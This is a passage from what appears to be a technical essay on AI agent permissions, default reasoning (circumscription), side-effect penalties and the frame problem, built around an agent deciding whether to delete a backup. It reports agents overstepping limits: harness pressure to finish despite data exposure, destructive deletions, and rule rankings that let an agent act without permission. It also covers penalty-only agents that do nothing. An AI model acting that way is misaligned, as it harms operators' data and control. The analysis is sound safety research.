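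The same researchers took up that case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020). A robot has to turn off a switch, and every route there changes something it has not been told it may change. One route dirties a carpet. The others involve moving one of two boxes and opening a door. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or knows there is none. If there is none, it stops and tells the user it cannot reach the goal safely.

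The order in which the robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. In one example from the paper, two routes both change a feature that the user permits with probability 0.5. Each route also changes one feature of its own, permitted with probability 0.6. Asking first about the shared feature takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. A robot that picks the route most likely to be allowed, and asks first about the feature on that route most likely to be permitted, needs 2.24 on average.

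OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also requires an assistant to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If the assistant cannot finish the task within that scope, it should notify the user and seek approval. But the scope can come from a product's design rather than a list of actions, and it includes acceptable side effects, so an agent could treat a routine quota request as already agreed.

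That flexibility answers the main objection to the permission axiom as written above, which is that the axiom would block the quota request as well as the deletion. OpenAI considers it impractical to confirm every step and warns that asking about trivial ones may lead users to approve everything automatically. Users who do that would also approve the deletion.

An agent's surroundings can reintroduce the goal axiom after its developer has rejected it. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, examined the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and often tells it to keep going until the task is done. Such instructions could override a model's decision to stop. In one case, a user wanted customer support files to be downloadable without a login. The model noted in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive data, and it planned to pause and reconsider. Because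 the user had explicitly asked for the change, the case is better evidence of pressure to finish than of how a model interprets what a task leaves unsaid. A shortage of space can create similar pressure. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), requests that emphasized the shortage pushed computer-using agents toward destructive deletion.

### Comparing plans by subset, count or weight

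Even when the agent has a harmless route, subset comparison may not select it. Suppose the storage service is working again, but the agent must use another unmentioned action, `open_ticket`, before it can request quota. There are again two minimal sets of unmentioned actions, one with only `delete_backup` and one with `open_ticket` and `request_quota`. Neither set is a subset of the other, so the comparison does not prefer two harmless steps to one harmful step, or the reverse. The same is true of the robot's choice between the carpet and a box plus a door.

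Counting the unnamed actions would favor deleting the backup, which is one action, over filing the ticket and requesting quota, which are two. The count also depends on how developers divide the work into commands. If a developer combines the ticket and the quota request into one command, the two plans tie, and whether the agent deletes the backup shouldn't depend on that choice.

A designer can give each action a weight and add the weights up. If deletion weighs 10 and every other action weighs 1, the quota route totals 2, far less than deletion, so the agent chooses it. The weights still allow trade-offs that the designer may not want. If a harmless route had eleven unnamed steps, it would total 11, and the agent would delete the backup instead.

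If the list of actions is finite and all weights are positive, the plan with the lowest total weight always has a minimal set of unnamed actions, because dropping an unnecessary action lowers the total. Conversely, the designer can give any minimal set the lowest total by assigning tiny weights to its members and a large weight to every other unnamed action. Any plan that reaches the goal with a different set must then include at least one heavily weighted action, because otherwise its set would be a smaller one inside the minimal set. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses the answer, and can choose any that subset comparison leaves open.

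McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription does not provide for weighing evidence and suits information that permits snap decisions. He added that in many cases people describe as weighing, the weights are so lopsided that defaults work better. The backup may be such a case, since few engineers would need to know whether deletion weighs 10 or 12 to prefer opening a ticket. They would still need to tell the agent that deletion is destructive, which the formula does not include.

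Weights also allow the goal to fail without a separate axiom. Suppose completing the migration has value v, deleting the backup carries a penalty of w, and doing nothing has value zero. If deletion is the only way to complete the migration, the agent deletes the backup when v is greater than w and stops when v is less than w. The goal axiom has the same effect as setting no upper limit on v, and the permission axiom does the same for w.

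### Penalties for side effects, 2017–2020

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by seeking a high numerical reward. The reward usually describes the task and leaves out most of what the program should avoid while doing it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) related this to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In both cases the list is too long to write. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment, was built on the same premise. Penalizing an agent for the side effects in the test would be trivial, but it would not show whether the agent avoids the many others that nobody had listed.

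*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) distinguishes methods that redesign the reward, methods that constrain the agent's actions (as Zhang and colleagues did), and methods that keep the agent close to some baseline. The baseline methods need a measure of distance, and an early choice was to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state.

Krakovna and colleagues showed that this stops working when the task requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette gets the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, so it has no reason to avoid the fire. If the migration had to destroy the old table, deleting the backup as well would add no penalty.

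Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, uses a finer measure. It penalizes an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty for action a in state s as:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on the i-th other goal after taking a given action. The penalty is divided by a scaling term, which can be the sum of the Qᵢ values for the baseline action. The agent's adjusted reward is its task reward minus λ times this scaled penalty, so a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

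We can apply the method to the disk-space example with invented numbers. Suppose the other goals are restoring yesterday's data and loading a large file. If the agent does nothing, it can expect 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Deleting the backup changes these to 0 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.5. Requesting quota leaves the first at 0.9 and raises the second to 0.8, for a penalty of 0.6. Improvements count too, because the method penalizes change in either direction. Dividing by the baseline total of 1.1 gives about 1.36 for deletion and 0.55 for the quota request. If we treat each route as a single action that earns a task reward of 1, the agent behaves as follows.

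| λ | Both routes available | Only deletion available |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.73 | requests quota | deletes the backup |
| between 0.73 and 1.83 | requests quota | stops |
| above 1.83 | stops | stops |

Unlike subset comparison, the penalty always favors the quota request over deletion, because it depends on what each action does. The middle row is probably what the operator wants, but nothing in the method selects it. Overman and Bayati list the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the method's limitations.

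Krakovna and colleagues set the weight of a related penalty as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its task. This rule amounts to the goal axiom. If the agent could complete its task only by deleting the backup, a designer following the rule would lower the weight until the agent deleted it.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible may take food away from a person who is eating it, because eating the food makes tasks involving it impossible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues gave credit only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. In small grid worlds, this agent avoided both side effects and interference.

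One recommendation is to run the default course, in which the agent does nothing, from the beginning of the task, because restarting it at every step can hide delayed effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the default course restarts once the door is open, doing nothing already leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

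### Side-effect research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) restarts it at every step to avoid penalizing one effect repeatedly and to guarantee that inaction carries no penalty. It also penalizes only changes for the worse, so freeing disk space would carry no penalty. The weights are also still a matter of judgment. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalizes changes to all the others, with a penalty weight of 10 for two algorithms and 2 for a third.

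Other recent work applies penalties to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati replaced the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, and adjusted λ after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the latest action, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and an action with no loss lowers it by 0.005. The long-run loss rate provably settles at or below the target α, provided that enough caution makes harmful actions stop. Measured loss rates closely matched the targets on a modified set of coding tasks and in text-based games.

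The designer no longer has to guess λ, but must choose α and decide what counts as a loss. The guarantee concerns an average over many actions, so it suits frequent, recoverable mistakes. It is less suited to irreversible ones, such as deleting the only backup, because raising λ afterward doesn't undo them.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, kept the reward for finishing the task and added penalties for particular bad actions, such as destructive shell commands. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained on outcomes alone. It succeeded on about 10 percent of tasks and the other model on about 12 percent, a difference within the variation between training runs. Because both success rates are low, the result is better evidence about harm than about usefulness. The penalized model still took about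 three times as many productive actions as the other, so it was not passive.

When Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for finishing, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The same would happen in the staging example if the designer dropped the goal and only minimized unnamed actions, since an agent that does nothing satisfies that policy perfectly.

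*RLVP* can penalize a bad action only if a rule recognizes it, so the method in effect permits unmentioned actions by default. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent proposals to put information about effects into the tool's interface, where an agent could learn that `delete_backup` is destructive without the operator mentioning it. In the paper's own experiments, small models trained on examples of actions they must not produce. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

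## Ranking defaults when they conflict

A designer who cannot give every action a weight may still know that some defaults matter more than others. In the staging example, "actions inside staging are permitted" and "destructive actions are not permitted" conflict on `delete_backup`, and minimizing abnormality does not determine which one applies. To resolve such conflicts, McCarthy first wrote extra axioms that switch off a default wherever a more specific one applies, and later ranked the defaults.

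### Switching a default off

McCarthy gave each of his bird defaults its own aspect of abnormality:

- ∀x (¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬Flies(x))
- ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → Flies(x))

Suppose Tweety is a bird. If he flies, he is abnormal in aspect 1, and if he doesn't, he is abnormal in aspect 2. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so it follows only that he is abnormal in one aspect or the other.

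McCarthy resolved this with what he called a cancellation of inheritance axiom, ∀x (Bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x))). Every bird is now abnormal in aspect 1 whether or not it flies. Assuming that Tweety doesn't fly would no longer avoid that abnormality and would add one in aspect 2, so he flies. Ostriches need two more axioms. One makes them abnormal in aspect 2, which blocks the default that birds fly, and the other adds a default that ostriches don't. Every other kind of flightless bird also needs two axioms.

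The staging agent can use the same technique with three defaults:

- ∀x (¬ab1(x) → ¬Permitted(x))
- ∀x (InStaging(x) ∧ ¬ab2(x) → Permitted(x))
- ∀x (Destructive(x) ∧ ¬ab3(x) → ¬Permitted(x))

Reading and writing staging data, running the tests and deleting the backup are staging actions. Emailing customers and requesting quota happen outside staging. Only `delete_backup` is destructive. If the designer adds that every staging action is ab1 and every destructive action is ab2, the agent may run the tests but may not delete the backup.

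Most engineers would want that answer, but a cancelled default stays cancelled even when the reason for cancelling it no longer applies. Suppose the operator adds that deleting an expired backup is an exception to the ban on destruction, and this backup has expired. All three defaults are now cancelled for `delete_backup`, so its status is undecided, even though it is still an action inside staging.

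The designer also has to know which defaults each new one overrides. McCarthy doubted that people store knowledge this way, since someone can say that birds fly without thinking of a general rule that things don't. He sketched a version that treats classes and properties as objects, so that general axioms can cancel a default when a more specific class contradicts it.

His uniform policy failed for Tweety the canary because his axioms cancelled the general default for birds but did not say that canaries are birds, so nothing cancelled it for Tweety. A designer could easily make the same mistake by adding the default "read-only actions are permitted" to the three above without an axiom that cancels the general refusal for read-only actions. A command that reads production logs is outside staging, so no existing axiom cancels the refusal for it, and the agent cannot tell whether it may run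 the command.

### Comparing one rank at a time

*More on circumscription* (1982), an early draft from McCarthy's files, noted that some applications seem to require priorities. His 1985 draft defined prioritized circumscription, which minimizes some predicates before others. It accepts more exceptions at a lower rank to avoid one at a higher rank.

Yuan and Wang, in *On Reducing Parallel Circumscription*, give the definition for any number of ranks. Let P₁ > P₂ > … > Pₙ be the minimized predicates, with the most important first. A rival list p₁, …, pₙ is better than P₁, …, Pₙ if the two lists differ and this holds for every i:

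(p₁ = P₁ ∧ … ∧ pᵢ₋₁ = Pᵢ₋₁) → pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ

Here pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ means that everything in pᵢ is also in Pᵢ. The comparison starts at the top rank. If one model has a strictly smaller set of exceptions there, it is preferred, however many exceptions it has further down. If the sets are equal, the comparison moves to the next rank. This is called a lexicographic order because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Unlike two letters, however, two different sets may have no order between them. If neither model's top-ranked exceptions contain the other's, the models are incomparable, regardless of their exceptions at lower ranks.

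Lifschitz proved in 1985 that prioritized circumscription is equivalent to a conjunction of ordinary ones:

CIRC[A; P₁ > … > Pₙ; Z] ≡ CIRC[A; P₁; P₂, …, Pₙ, Z] ∧ CIRC[A; P₂; P₃, …, Pₙ, Z] ∧ … ∧ CIRC[A; Pₙ; Z]

Each conjunct minimizes one predicate and lets all the lower-ranked ones vary. The higher-ranked predicates are neither minimized nor varied in that conjunct, so they stay fixed. Ranking is therefore one way of choosing which predicates to minimize, vary and fix.

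Prioritized circumscription differs from formula circumscription, which changes the condition to minimize but still compares models by whether one set contains another. McCarthy thought the ranked order did not seem to reduce to ordinary formula circumscription. Doherty and Szałas's *Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences and Cardinalities using Generalized Circumscription* uses a more general form, also due to Lifschitz, that covers both because any reflexive and transitive relation can replace set inclusion. The order can depend on circumstances, as in an example the paper takes from Brewka, in which a diner prefers beer to wine with beef and wine to beer with anything else.

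For a finite list of actions, a designer can move the ranking back into the conditions. *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (Grosof, 2013) gives an algorithm that turns any ranked set of propositional defaults into an equivalent unranked set. For example, leaving the general default aside, permitting `delete_backup` makes it ab3, and refusing it makes it ab2. The designer can rank ab3 above ab2 by minimizing three conditions together: "ab3", "ab3 or ab2" and "ab3 and ab2". Refusal satisfies only the second, whereas permission satisfies the first two, so refusal is strictly better by set inclusion. A reader would then have to work out the ranking from the conditions.

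### The three defaults with and without ranks

Suppose we now remove the cancellation axioms, minimize ab1, ab2 and ab3, hold InStaging and Destructive fixed, and let Permitted vary. The description still permits the two named staging actions and forbids emailing customers.

Without ranks, `run_tests` has two minimal outcomes. Permitting it makes it an exception to the general refusal, and refusing it makes it an exception to the staging default. Permitting `delete_backup` makes it both ab1 and ab3, while refusing it makes it only ab2. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, although one is larger, so both outcomes are again minimal. The two actions are independent, so there are four minimal combinations, and circumscription doesn't decide either action. The agent is not permitted to request quota, because permitting that would create an exception and refusing it creates none.

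Suppose next that ab3 ranks above ab2, and ab2 above ab1. No action has to be ab3, so the agent is not allowed to delete the backup. Because deletion is forbidden, `delete_backup` has to be ab2, but `run_tests` doesn't, so the agent is allowed to run the tests. Allowing the quota request would add an avoidable exception to ab1, so the agent is not allowed to make it.

There are six strict rankings of the three predicates, and they lead to only three different results.

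| Ranking | `run_tests` | `delete_backup` | `request_quota` |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undecided | undecided | not permitted |
| ab3 > ab2 > ab1 | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| ab3 > ab1 > ab2 | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted |
| ab2 highest, others in either order | permitted | permitted | not permitted |
| ab1 highest, others in either order | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted |

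When ab1 ranks highest, the only exceptions to refusal are the two actions that the description permits. The staging default permits no additional actions, so the result is the same as plain default-deny.

The ranking ab3 > ab2 > ab1 also handles the expired backup. Once deleting the backup is an exception to the ban on destruction, the staging default applies again and the agent may delete it. McCarthy's ostrich example works similarly. If exceptions to "birds fly" rank above exceptions to "things don't fly", and ostriches are exceptions to "birds fly", then the general default applies to them, so no separate axiom is needed to conclude that they don't fly.

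Ranking defaults is stricter than most ways of weighting them, because one exception at a higher rank counts for more than any number of exceptions at lower ranks. With six actions, though, weights of 49, 7 and 1 for the three ranks would have the same effect, since six exceptions at each of the two lower ranks total only 48.

### Specificity, authority and harm

Ranks most often come from specificity. *A Theorem Prover for Prioritized Circumscription* describes priorities as necessary for almost all applications of non-monotonic reasoning. It gives the usual view that defaults about a subclass should override defaults about the larger class. Gelfond and Lifschitz apply this principle to penguins, ranking "penguins normally don't fly" above "birds normally fly".

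In the staging example, ab2 and ab3 should both rank above ab1 by specificity, because staging actions and destructive actions are each a narrower class than all actions. Specificity does not rank ab2 against ab3, because neither class contains the other. The only destructive action on the agent's short list is in staging, but an agent can also destroy data elsewhere, and many staging actions destroy nothing. If the designer ranks both above ab1 but leaves them unranked against each other, the agent may run the tests and may not request quota, but whether it may delete the backup remains undecided.

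The standard example of such a tie, which McCarthy takes from Reiter, is Richard Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and neither group contains the other. McCarthy's circumscription concludes that Nixon is an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican and leaves open whether he is a pacifist. McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion follows without circumscription. The benefit is that circumscription avoids a contradiction, whereas a system that infers a negation from the lack of a proof would conclude that Nixon is neither a pacifist nor a non-pacifist.

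*Computing General First-order Parallel and Prioritized Circumscription* (Wan, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) breaks the tie over whether Nixon is a pacifist by assuming he is more likely to be a normal Quaker than a normal Republican. Ranking the Quaker exceptions higher then implies that he is a pacifist, while the reverse ranking would imply that he isn't. The choice of ranking has to rest on knowledge of Nixon or the two groups that the original statements don't contain.

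A conflict can also be a sign that neither default applies. In another of Reiter's examples, people normally live in their spouse's city and in their employer's city, but one man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Circumscription implies that he lives in one of the two cities. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied with this, because learning that at least one of the defaults fails makes it more likely that both do. He noted that using the same aspect of abnormality for both defaults would leave the man's city completely open. A conflict over `delete_backup` may similarly mean that whoever wrote the defaults never considered backups, which would be a reason to ask the operator instead of ranking one default higher.

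Grosof, in *Reformulating Non-Monotonic Theories For Inference and Updating*, lists reliability and authority, along with specificity, as sources of precedence. He argues that a reasoner should be able to leave some defaults unranked against each other instead of forcing them all into numbered levels. In his example, people normally go to work on weekdays, but they stay away if they have the flu, and a fire or earthquake takes precedence over the flu rule. A work group normally meets on Tuesdays, unless its boss is on vacation, and its members come in for meetings. One Tuesday, Ed, a member of the group, has the flu and the boss is not away. Nobody has ranked the flu rule against the meeting rule, so whether Ed goes to work is undecided.

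Numbered priority levels would settle this conflict by accident. If emergencies are at level 3, flu and the boss's vacation at level 2, and ordinary workdays and Tuesday meetings at level 1, then flu outranks the meeting and Ed stays home. Each number looks reasonable next to the rule it was meant to override, but nobody decided that flu should outrank the meeting. An agent whose rules carry priority numbers can likewise acquire permissions or prohibitions that nobody chose.

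Authority can conflict with specificity. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an organization that bans exporting any dataset and a project whose policy lets its members export a particular one. The organization has more authority, but the project's rule is more specific. Their system lets someone state that the project's permission takes precedence, but it does not derive that precedence from authority or specificity.

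The best reason to rank ab3 above ab2 is that a wrong deletion is harder to correct than a wrong refusal. An operator whose backups are copied elsewhere every hour might reasonably choose the opposite ranking.

### Conflict rules in access-control systems

Designers of access-control systems face the same conflicts and usually settle them with one rule for the whole system. In *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations*, Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian distinguish four ways of handling a request that is both authorized and denied. The system can give precedence to denials, to permissions or to neither, or it can treat the conflict as an error in the specification.

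We can compare these methods with the ranked defaults by treating the staging default as an authorization, the destructive default as a denial, and refusal as the fallback when neither applies. If denials take precedence, the agent may run the tests but may not delete the backup or request quota. This matches the ranking ab3 > ab2 > ab1. If permissions take precedence, the agent may also delete the backup, as when ab2 ranks highest. If neither takes precedence, the two entries for `delete_backup` cancel out, so the fallback applies and the agent may not delete the backup. A system that falls back on permission would allow the deletion. The fourth method would reject the specification until someone resolved the conflict.

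Rules that favor the most specific entry can work in more than one way, so they need to be spelled out. Jajodia and colleagues apply them to groups of users. Suppose engineers may read a file but contractors may not, and the contractors and the database team are both subgroups of the engineers. One person belongs to both subgroups. In one version of the rule, the contractors' denial overrides the engineers' permission for every contractor, so this person may not read the file. In another version, the denial blocks only the permission inherited through the contractors' group. This person still inherits the permission through the database team, so the system needs a further rule to settle the conflict between the permission and the denial.

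Jajodia and colleagues require every request to end in exactly one decision, grant or deny. They criticize an earlier approach based on default logic, another non-monotonic formalism, partly because it may produce neither. Circumscription can also leave a request undecided. The criticism is fair for a file server, which has to answer at once. An agent that can ask its operator has less need for a rule that settles every request, and a forced decision would hide the conflict in its instructions.

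Joshi and colleagues compare how current policy engines, the programs that check an action against written rules, resolve conflicts. Cedar always lets a prohibition override a permission. XACML attaches a combining method to each set of policies, and OPA resolves conflicts by the order in which policies are loaded. Their own system, AgenticRei, stores each priority as a separate statement naming the stronger rule and the weaker one, so that an auditor can see it and a higher authority can control who changes it. In their example, a ban on exporting regulated data is overridden when an agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. The prototype only simulates the credential check, and the examples show what the policy language can express but don't test whether agents behave better under it.

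A fixed rule that prohibitions win is easy to predict, but it makes exceptions awkward. If the operator explicitly permits deleting an old backup, the general ban on destruction still blocks the deletion until someone rewrites the ban. With ranked defaults, the operator's permission is a fact, and `delete_backup` becomes an exception to the ban.

The way a rule is written can also hide a ranking. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out that, in logic programming, a predicate gets higher priority when it is negated in a rule's conditions than when it is the rule's conclusion. Two rules that are equivalent in ordinary logic can therefore rank exceptions differently. Circumscription treats equivalent axioms alike and takes its priorities from the policy, where a reviewer can find them.

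### Ranking permission against the goal

The agent's goal can be a default too. Let ab4 mark actions that the agent does without permission, and let ab5 be true if it fails to complete the migration:

- ∀x (Does(x) ∧ ¬ab4(x) → Permitted(x))
- ¬ab5 → the agent completes the migration

Assume, as before, that the migration needs disk space and that only the quota request or the deletion can free it. The agent's choices, its permissions and the outcome may all vary. The result depends both on whether the goal ranks below ab4 and on where the goal ranks among the permission defaults.

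| Ranking | Quota or deletion possible | Only deletion possible |
|---|---|---|
| ab3 > ab2 > ab1 > ab4 > ab5 | stops | stops |
| ab3 > ab2 > ab4 > ab5 > ab1 | requests quota | stops |
| ab4 > ab5 > ab3 > ab2 > ab1 | requests quota | deletes the backup |
| ab3 > ab2 > ab1 > ab5 > ab4 | does one, undecided which | deletes the backup |

In the first row, the agent works out what it may do before considering the goal. Neither way of freeing space is permitted, so it leaves the migration unfinished.

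The second row changes only one thing, ranking the general refusal below the goal. The quota request is outside staging but nothing else forbids it, so the agent makes an exception to the general refusal and requests the space. It makes no exception for the deletion, because the ban on destruction still ranks above the goal. This resembles the legal rule that an agent may take necessary steps, with a limit on how harmful they can be. But the limit covers only the harms the designer has named. If the migration required switching off a monitoring service, and that counted as neither destructive nor forbidden, the same ranking would permit it.

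The third row is the most dangerous, even though it appears to rank permission above the goal. Its top-ranked default is that the agent does only what it may do, but the defaults that determine what it may do rank below the goal. When only deletion can free space, the best model is one in which deletion is permitted, so the agent concludes that it may delete because the goal requires it. Ranking permission above the goal protects the backup only if the ban on destruction also ranks above the goal. A designer could also settle the permissions first and keep them fixed while the agent chooses a plan.

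In the last row, the agent recognizes that it lacks permission and goes ahead anyway. Some designers want a limited version of this. Joshi and colleagues cite AOPL-P, a policy language in which an agent weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the value of its goal and may deliberately break the rule when the stakes are high. A strict ranking cannot express this exception unless the designer adds a separate default for emergencies and ranks it too.

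### Whether the ranks already contain the answer

Someone who wants the agent to run the tests and keep the backup can choose the only one of the six rankings in the table that gives that result. One could object that the designer has then decided the answer and minimization only repeats it. There is little in McCarthy's draft to answer this objection. He expected prioritized circumscription to be the most natural and powerful variant, but he had no general method for stating priorities. He suggested adding axioms from which a program could deduce them, but reported that he had not been able to work this out.

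The defaults limit what a designer can get by ranking them. No order permits the deletion while forbidding the tests, because any order that makes the staging default strong enough to permit the deletion also permits the tests. A designer who wanted that combination would have to change the defaults or write an explicit exception.

A better reply is that the designer ranks kinds of action, which doesn't require knowing which actions will come up. Suppose the staging system has 300 commands. Three defaults and two comparisons between them determine whether the agent may use each one, if someone has recorded whether the command acts inside staging and whether it destroys data. If an engineer later adds a command that rebuilds an index inside staging, the agent may use it without anyone editing the permissions.

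Joshi and colleagues give a similar example about medical privacy. Their policy prohibits agents from reading protected health information, and a separate classification lists treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of it. The prohibition automatically covers any kind of record added to the classification. With a plain list of record types, a new type would be unprotected until someone noticed it was missing.

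Grosof's work on ranked defaults gives the reply some mathematical support. He showed that, for a broad class of defaults that each concern one thing at a time, the reasoning can be done separately for each named individual. The three permission defaults belong to this class, so adding a command does not change the conclusions about the other commands. These conclusions are no longer independent once the ranking includes the goal, because permission to request quota can then depend on whether another action would free the space.

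General ranks can also lead to answers their designer didn't foresee and doesn't like. Clearing a cache destroys data, so the ranking that protects the backup also prevents the agent from clearing a cache it could rebuild in a minute. The designer might respond by redefining "destructive" to cover only the loss of data that nobody can restore. Such surprises show that the ranks are more than a record of answers the designer had already chosen.

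It is less certain how well this works for a large set of rules. When Grosof wrote, non-monotonic systems as expressive as his had almost never been applied with more than about ten defaults. Each policy in Joshi and colleagues' paper includes at most two priorities. Neither paper measures how often a few general ranks give the answer people would want in cases nobody listed.

The reply also works only where defaults conflict. Requesting quota is outside staging and not destructive, so only the general refusal applies to it, and the answer is the same under all six rankings. If the designer reverses that default, so that actions are permitted unless abnormal, the agent may request quota under all six.

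## Silence about what an action changes

Permission defaults can protect a backup only if someone has recorded what each command does. Task descriptions usually leave out effects too. A description might permit the agent to write to a staging table without mentioning that the other tables stay the same, or that a backup made at noon will still exist at one o'clock. The agent must infer these facts to plan more than one step, because each step depends on what remains true after the previous one.

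### McCarthy's persistence axiom

This is the frame problem, which came up earlier with side-effect penalties. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, illustrate it with John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. One axiom makes a person awake after waking up. But the axioms don't imply that John is still awake after breakfast, because none of them rules out that breakfast puts people to sleep. A designer could add an axiom that does, but would need a similar one for almost every combination of a fact and an action. Forty tables and six commands already make 240 combinations.

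McCarthy hoped to replace these axioms with a default. *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem* (1978), a memo in his files, was a first attempt to derive that unmoved blocks stay where they are. By 1985, McCarthy had a set of axioms for blocks that someone can move and paint. With b for a block, s for a situation, and result(e, s) for the situation after event e happens in s, the axiom for location is:

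∀b ∀s ∀e (¬ab(aspect1(b, e, s)) → location(b, s) = location(b, result(e, s)))

A block stays where it is through an event unless it is abnormal in aspect 1 with respect to that event. A matching axiom covers color. Under other axioms, a block is abnormal in aspect 1 when someone moves it, and it ends up at its destination unless something prevents the move, such as its weight or another block on top. Minimizing abnormality should then imply that painting a block doesn't move it.

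A designer can add exceptions later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color as well as its location. A designer who hasn't thought of that case can still draw the ordinary conclusions about other moves.

McCarthy's axioms don't imply that a block stays where it was when a move fails. Attempting a move, even unsuccessfully, makes the block abnormal in aspect 1, so the persistence axiom doesn't apply. If the block is too heavy to move, the axiom about destinations doesn't apply either. Database axioms written on this pattern would not determine a table's contents after a failed write.

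### Load, wait, shoot

McCarthy presented his axioms as a solution to the frame problem for this blocks world. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested the same kind of axiom on a story with three events. A person is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. In slightly simplified notation, their axioms are:

- Holds(Alive, S0)
- ∀s Holds(Loaded, result(load, s))
- ∀s (Holds(Loaded, s) → ab(Alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, result(shoot, s)))
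- ∀f ∀e ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s)))

Under the third axiom, a shot from a loaded gun kills the person and counts as an exception to the person's staying alive. The fourth axiom is the persistence default, which covers every fact f. S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. The policy is to minimize *ab* and let the facts that hold in each situation vary.

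Since no axiom mentions an effect of waiting, the gun should still be loaded in S2 and the person should die. Reasoning forward from S0 gives that model. But we can also start at the end and assume that the shot is not an exception to the rule that a living person stays alive. Then the gun cannot be loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
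|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | ab(Alive, shoot, S2) | ab(Loaded, wait, S1) |

The table lists only abnormalities involving events that take place. Each model has one that the other lacks, so neither set contains the other. Neither abnormality can be removed without adding the other, because the shot is abnormal if the gun stays loaded and normal only if the gun has become unloaded. Both models are therefore minimal. Circumscription thus implies that the person is alive in S1 and S2 and that the gun is loaded in S1. It implies little about S3 and leaves open whether the person is alive then.

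Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's non-monotonic logic, so the problem is not peculiar to circumscription. They had not expected the problem, because conflicts usually involve two different defaults, like those about Quakers and Republicans. Here both abnormalities are exceptions to the same persistence axiom, so ranking persistence against another default would not resolve the conflict.

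Some researchers doubted that this mattered. In *Issue 98006* of a research newsletter (Shanahan and Hayes, 1998), Pat Hayes said he had never found the story problematic. Murray Shanahan replied that the story should be distinguished from the difficulty it illustrates, which arises only for certain approaches to the frame problem. Persistence by minimized abnormality is one of those approaches.

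### Back up, wait, delete

The staging agent can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the operator lets it back up the old table, wait for a nightly job to finish, and then delete the original. As a precaution, the delete command first checks for a backup and does nothing if there is none. The axioms are:

- Holds(Original, S0)
- ∀s Holds(Backup, result(take_backup, s))
- ∀s (Holds(Backup, s) → ab(Original, delete_original, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Original, result(delete_original, s)))
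- the same persistence axiom as before

If the backup still exists after the wait, the third axiom requires ab(Original, delete_original, S2). If it doesn't, the persistence axiom requires ab(Backup, wait, S1). Every model has at least one of these abnormalities, and no axiom requires both. One minimal model therefore contains only the first, and the agent deletes the original as planned. Another contains only the second, and the backup vanishes during the wait, so the command finds no backup and the original remains.

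The agent can still conclude that at least one copy survives, because the backup survives in the first model and the original in the second. It can't conclude that the backup survived the wait, that the deletion worked, or that there is now room for the migrated table. If the operator permits a further step only while a backup exists, the agent can't tell whether it may take that step after the wait.

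The difficulty depends on the safety check. If the command always deleted the original, ab(Original, delete_original, S2) would hold in every model. Losing the backup would then add an abnormality without avoiding one, and minimization would rule it out. But conditional effects are common in well-designed commands, and with each such condition, changing an earlier fact can avoid a later abnormality.

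### Preferring later abnormalities

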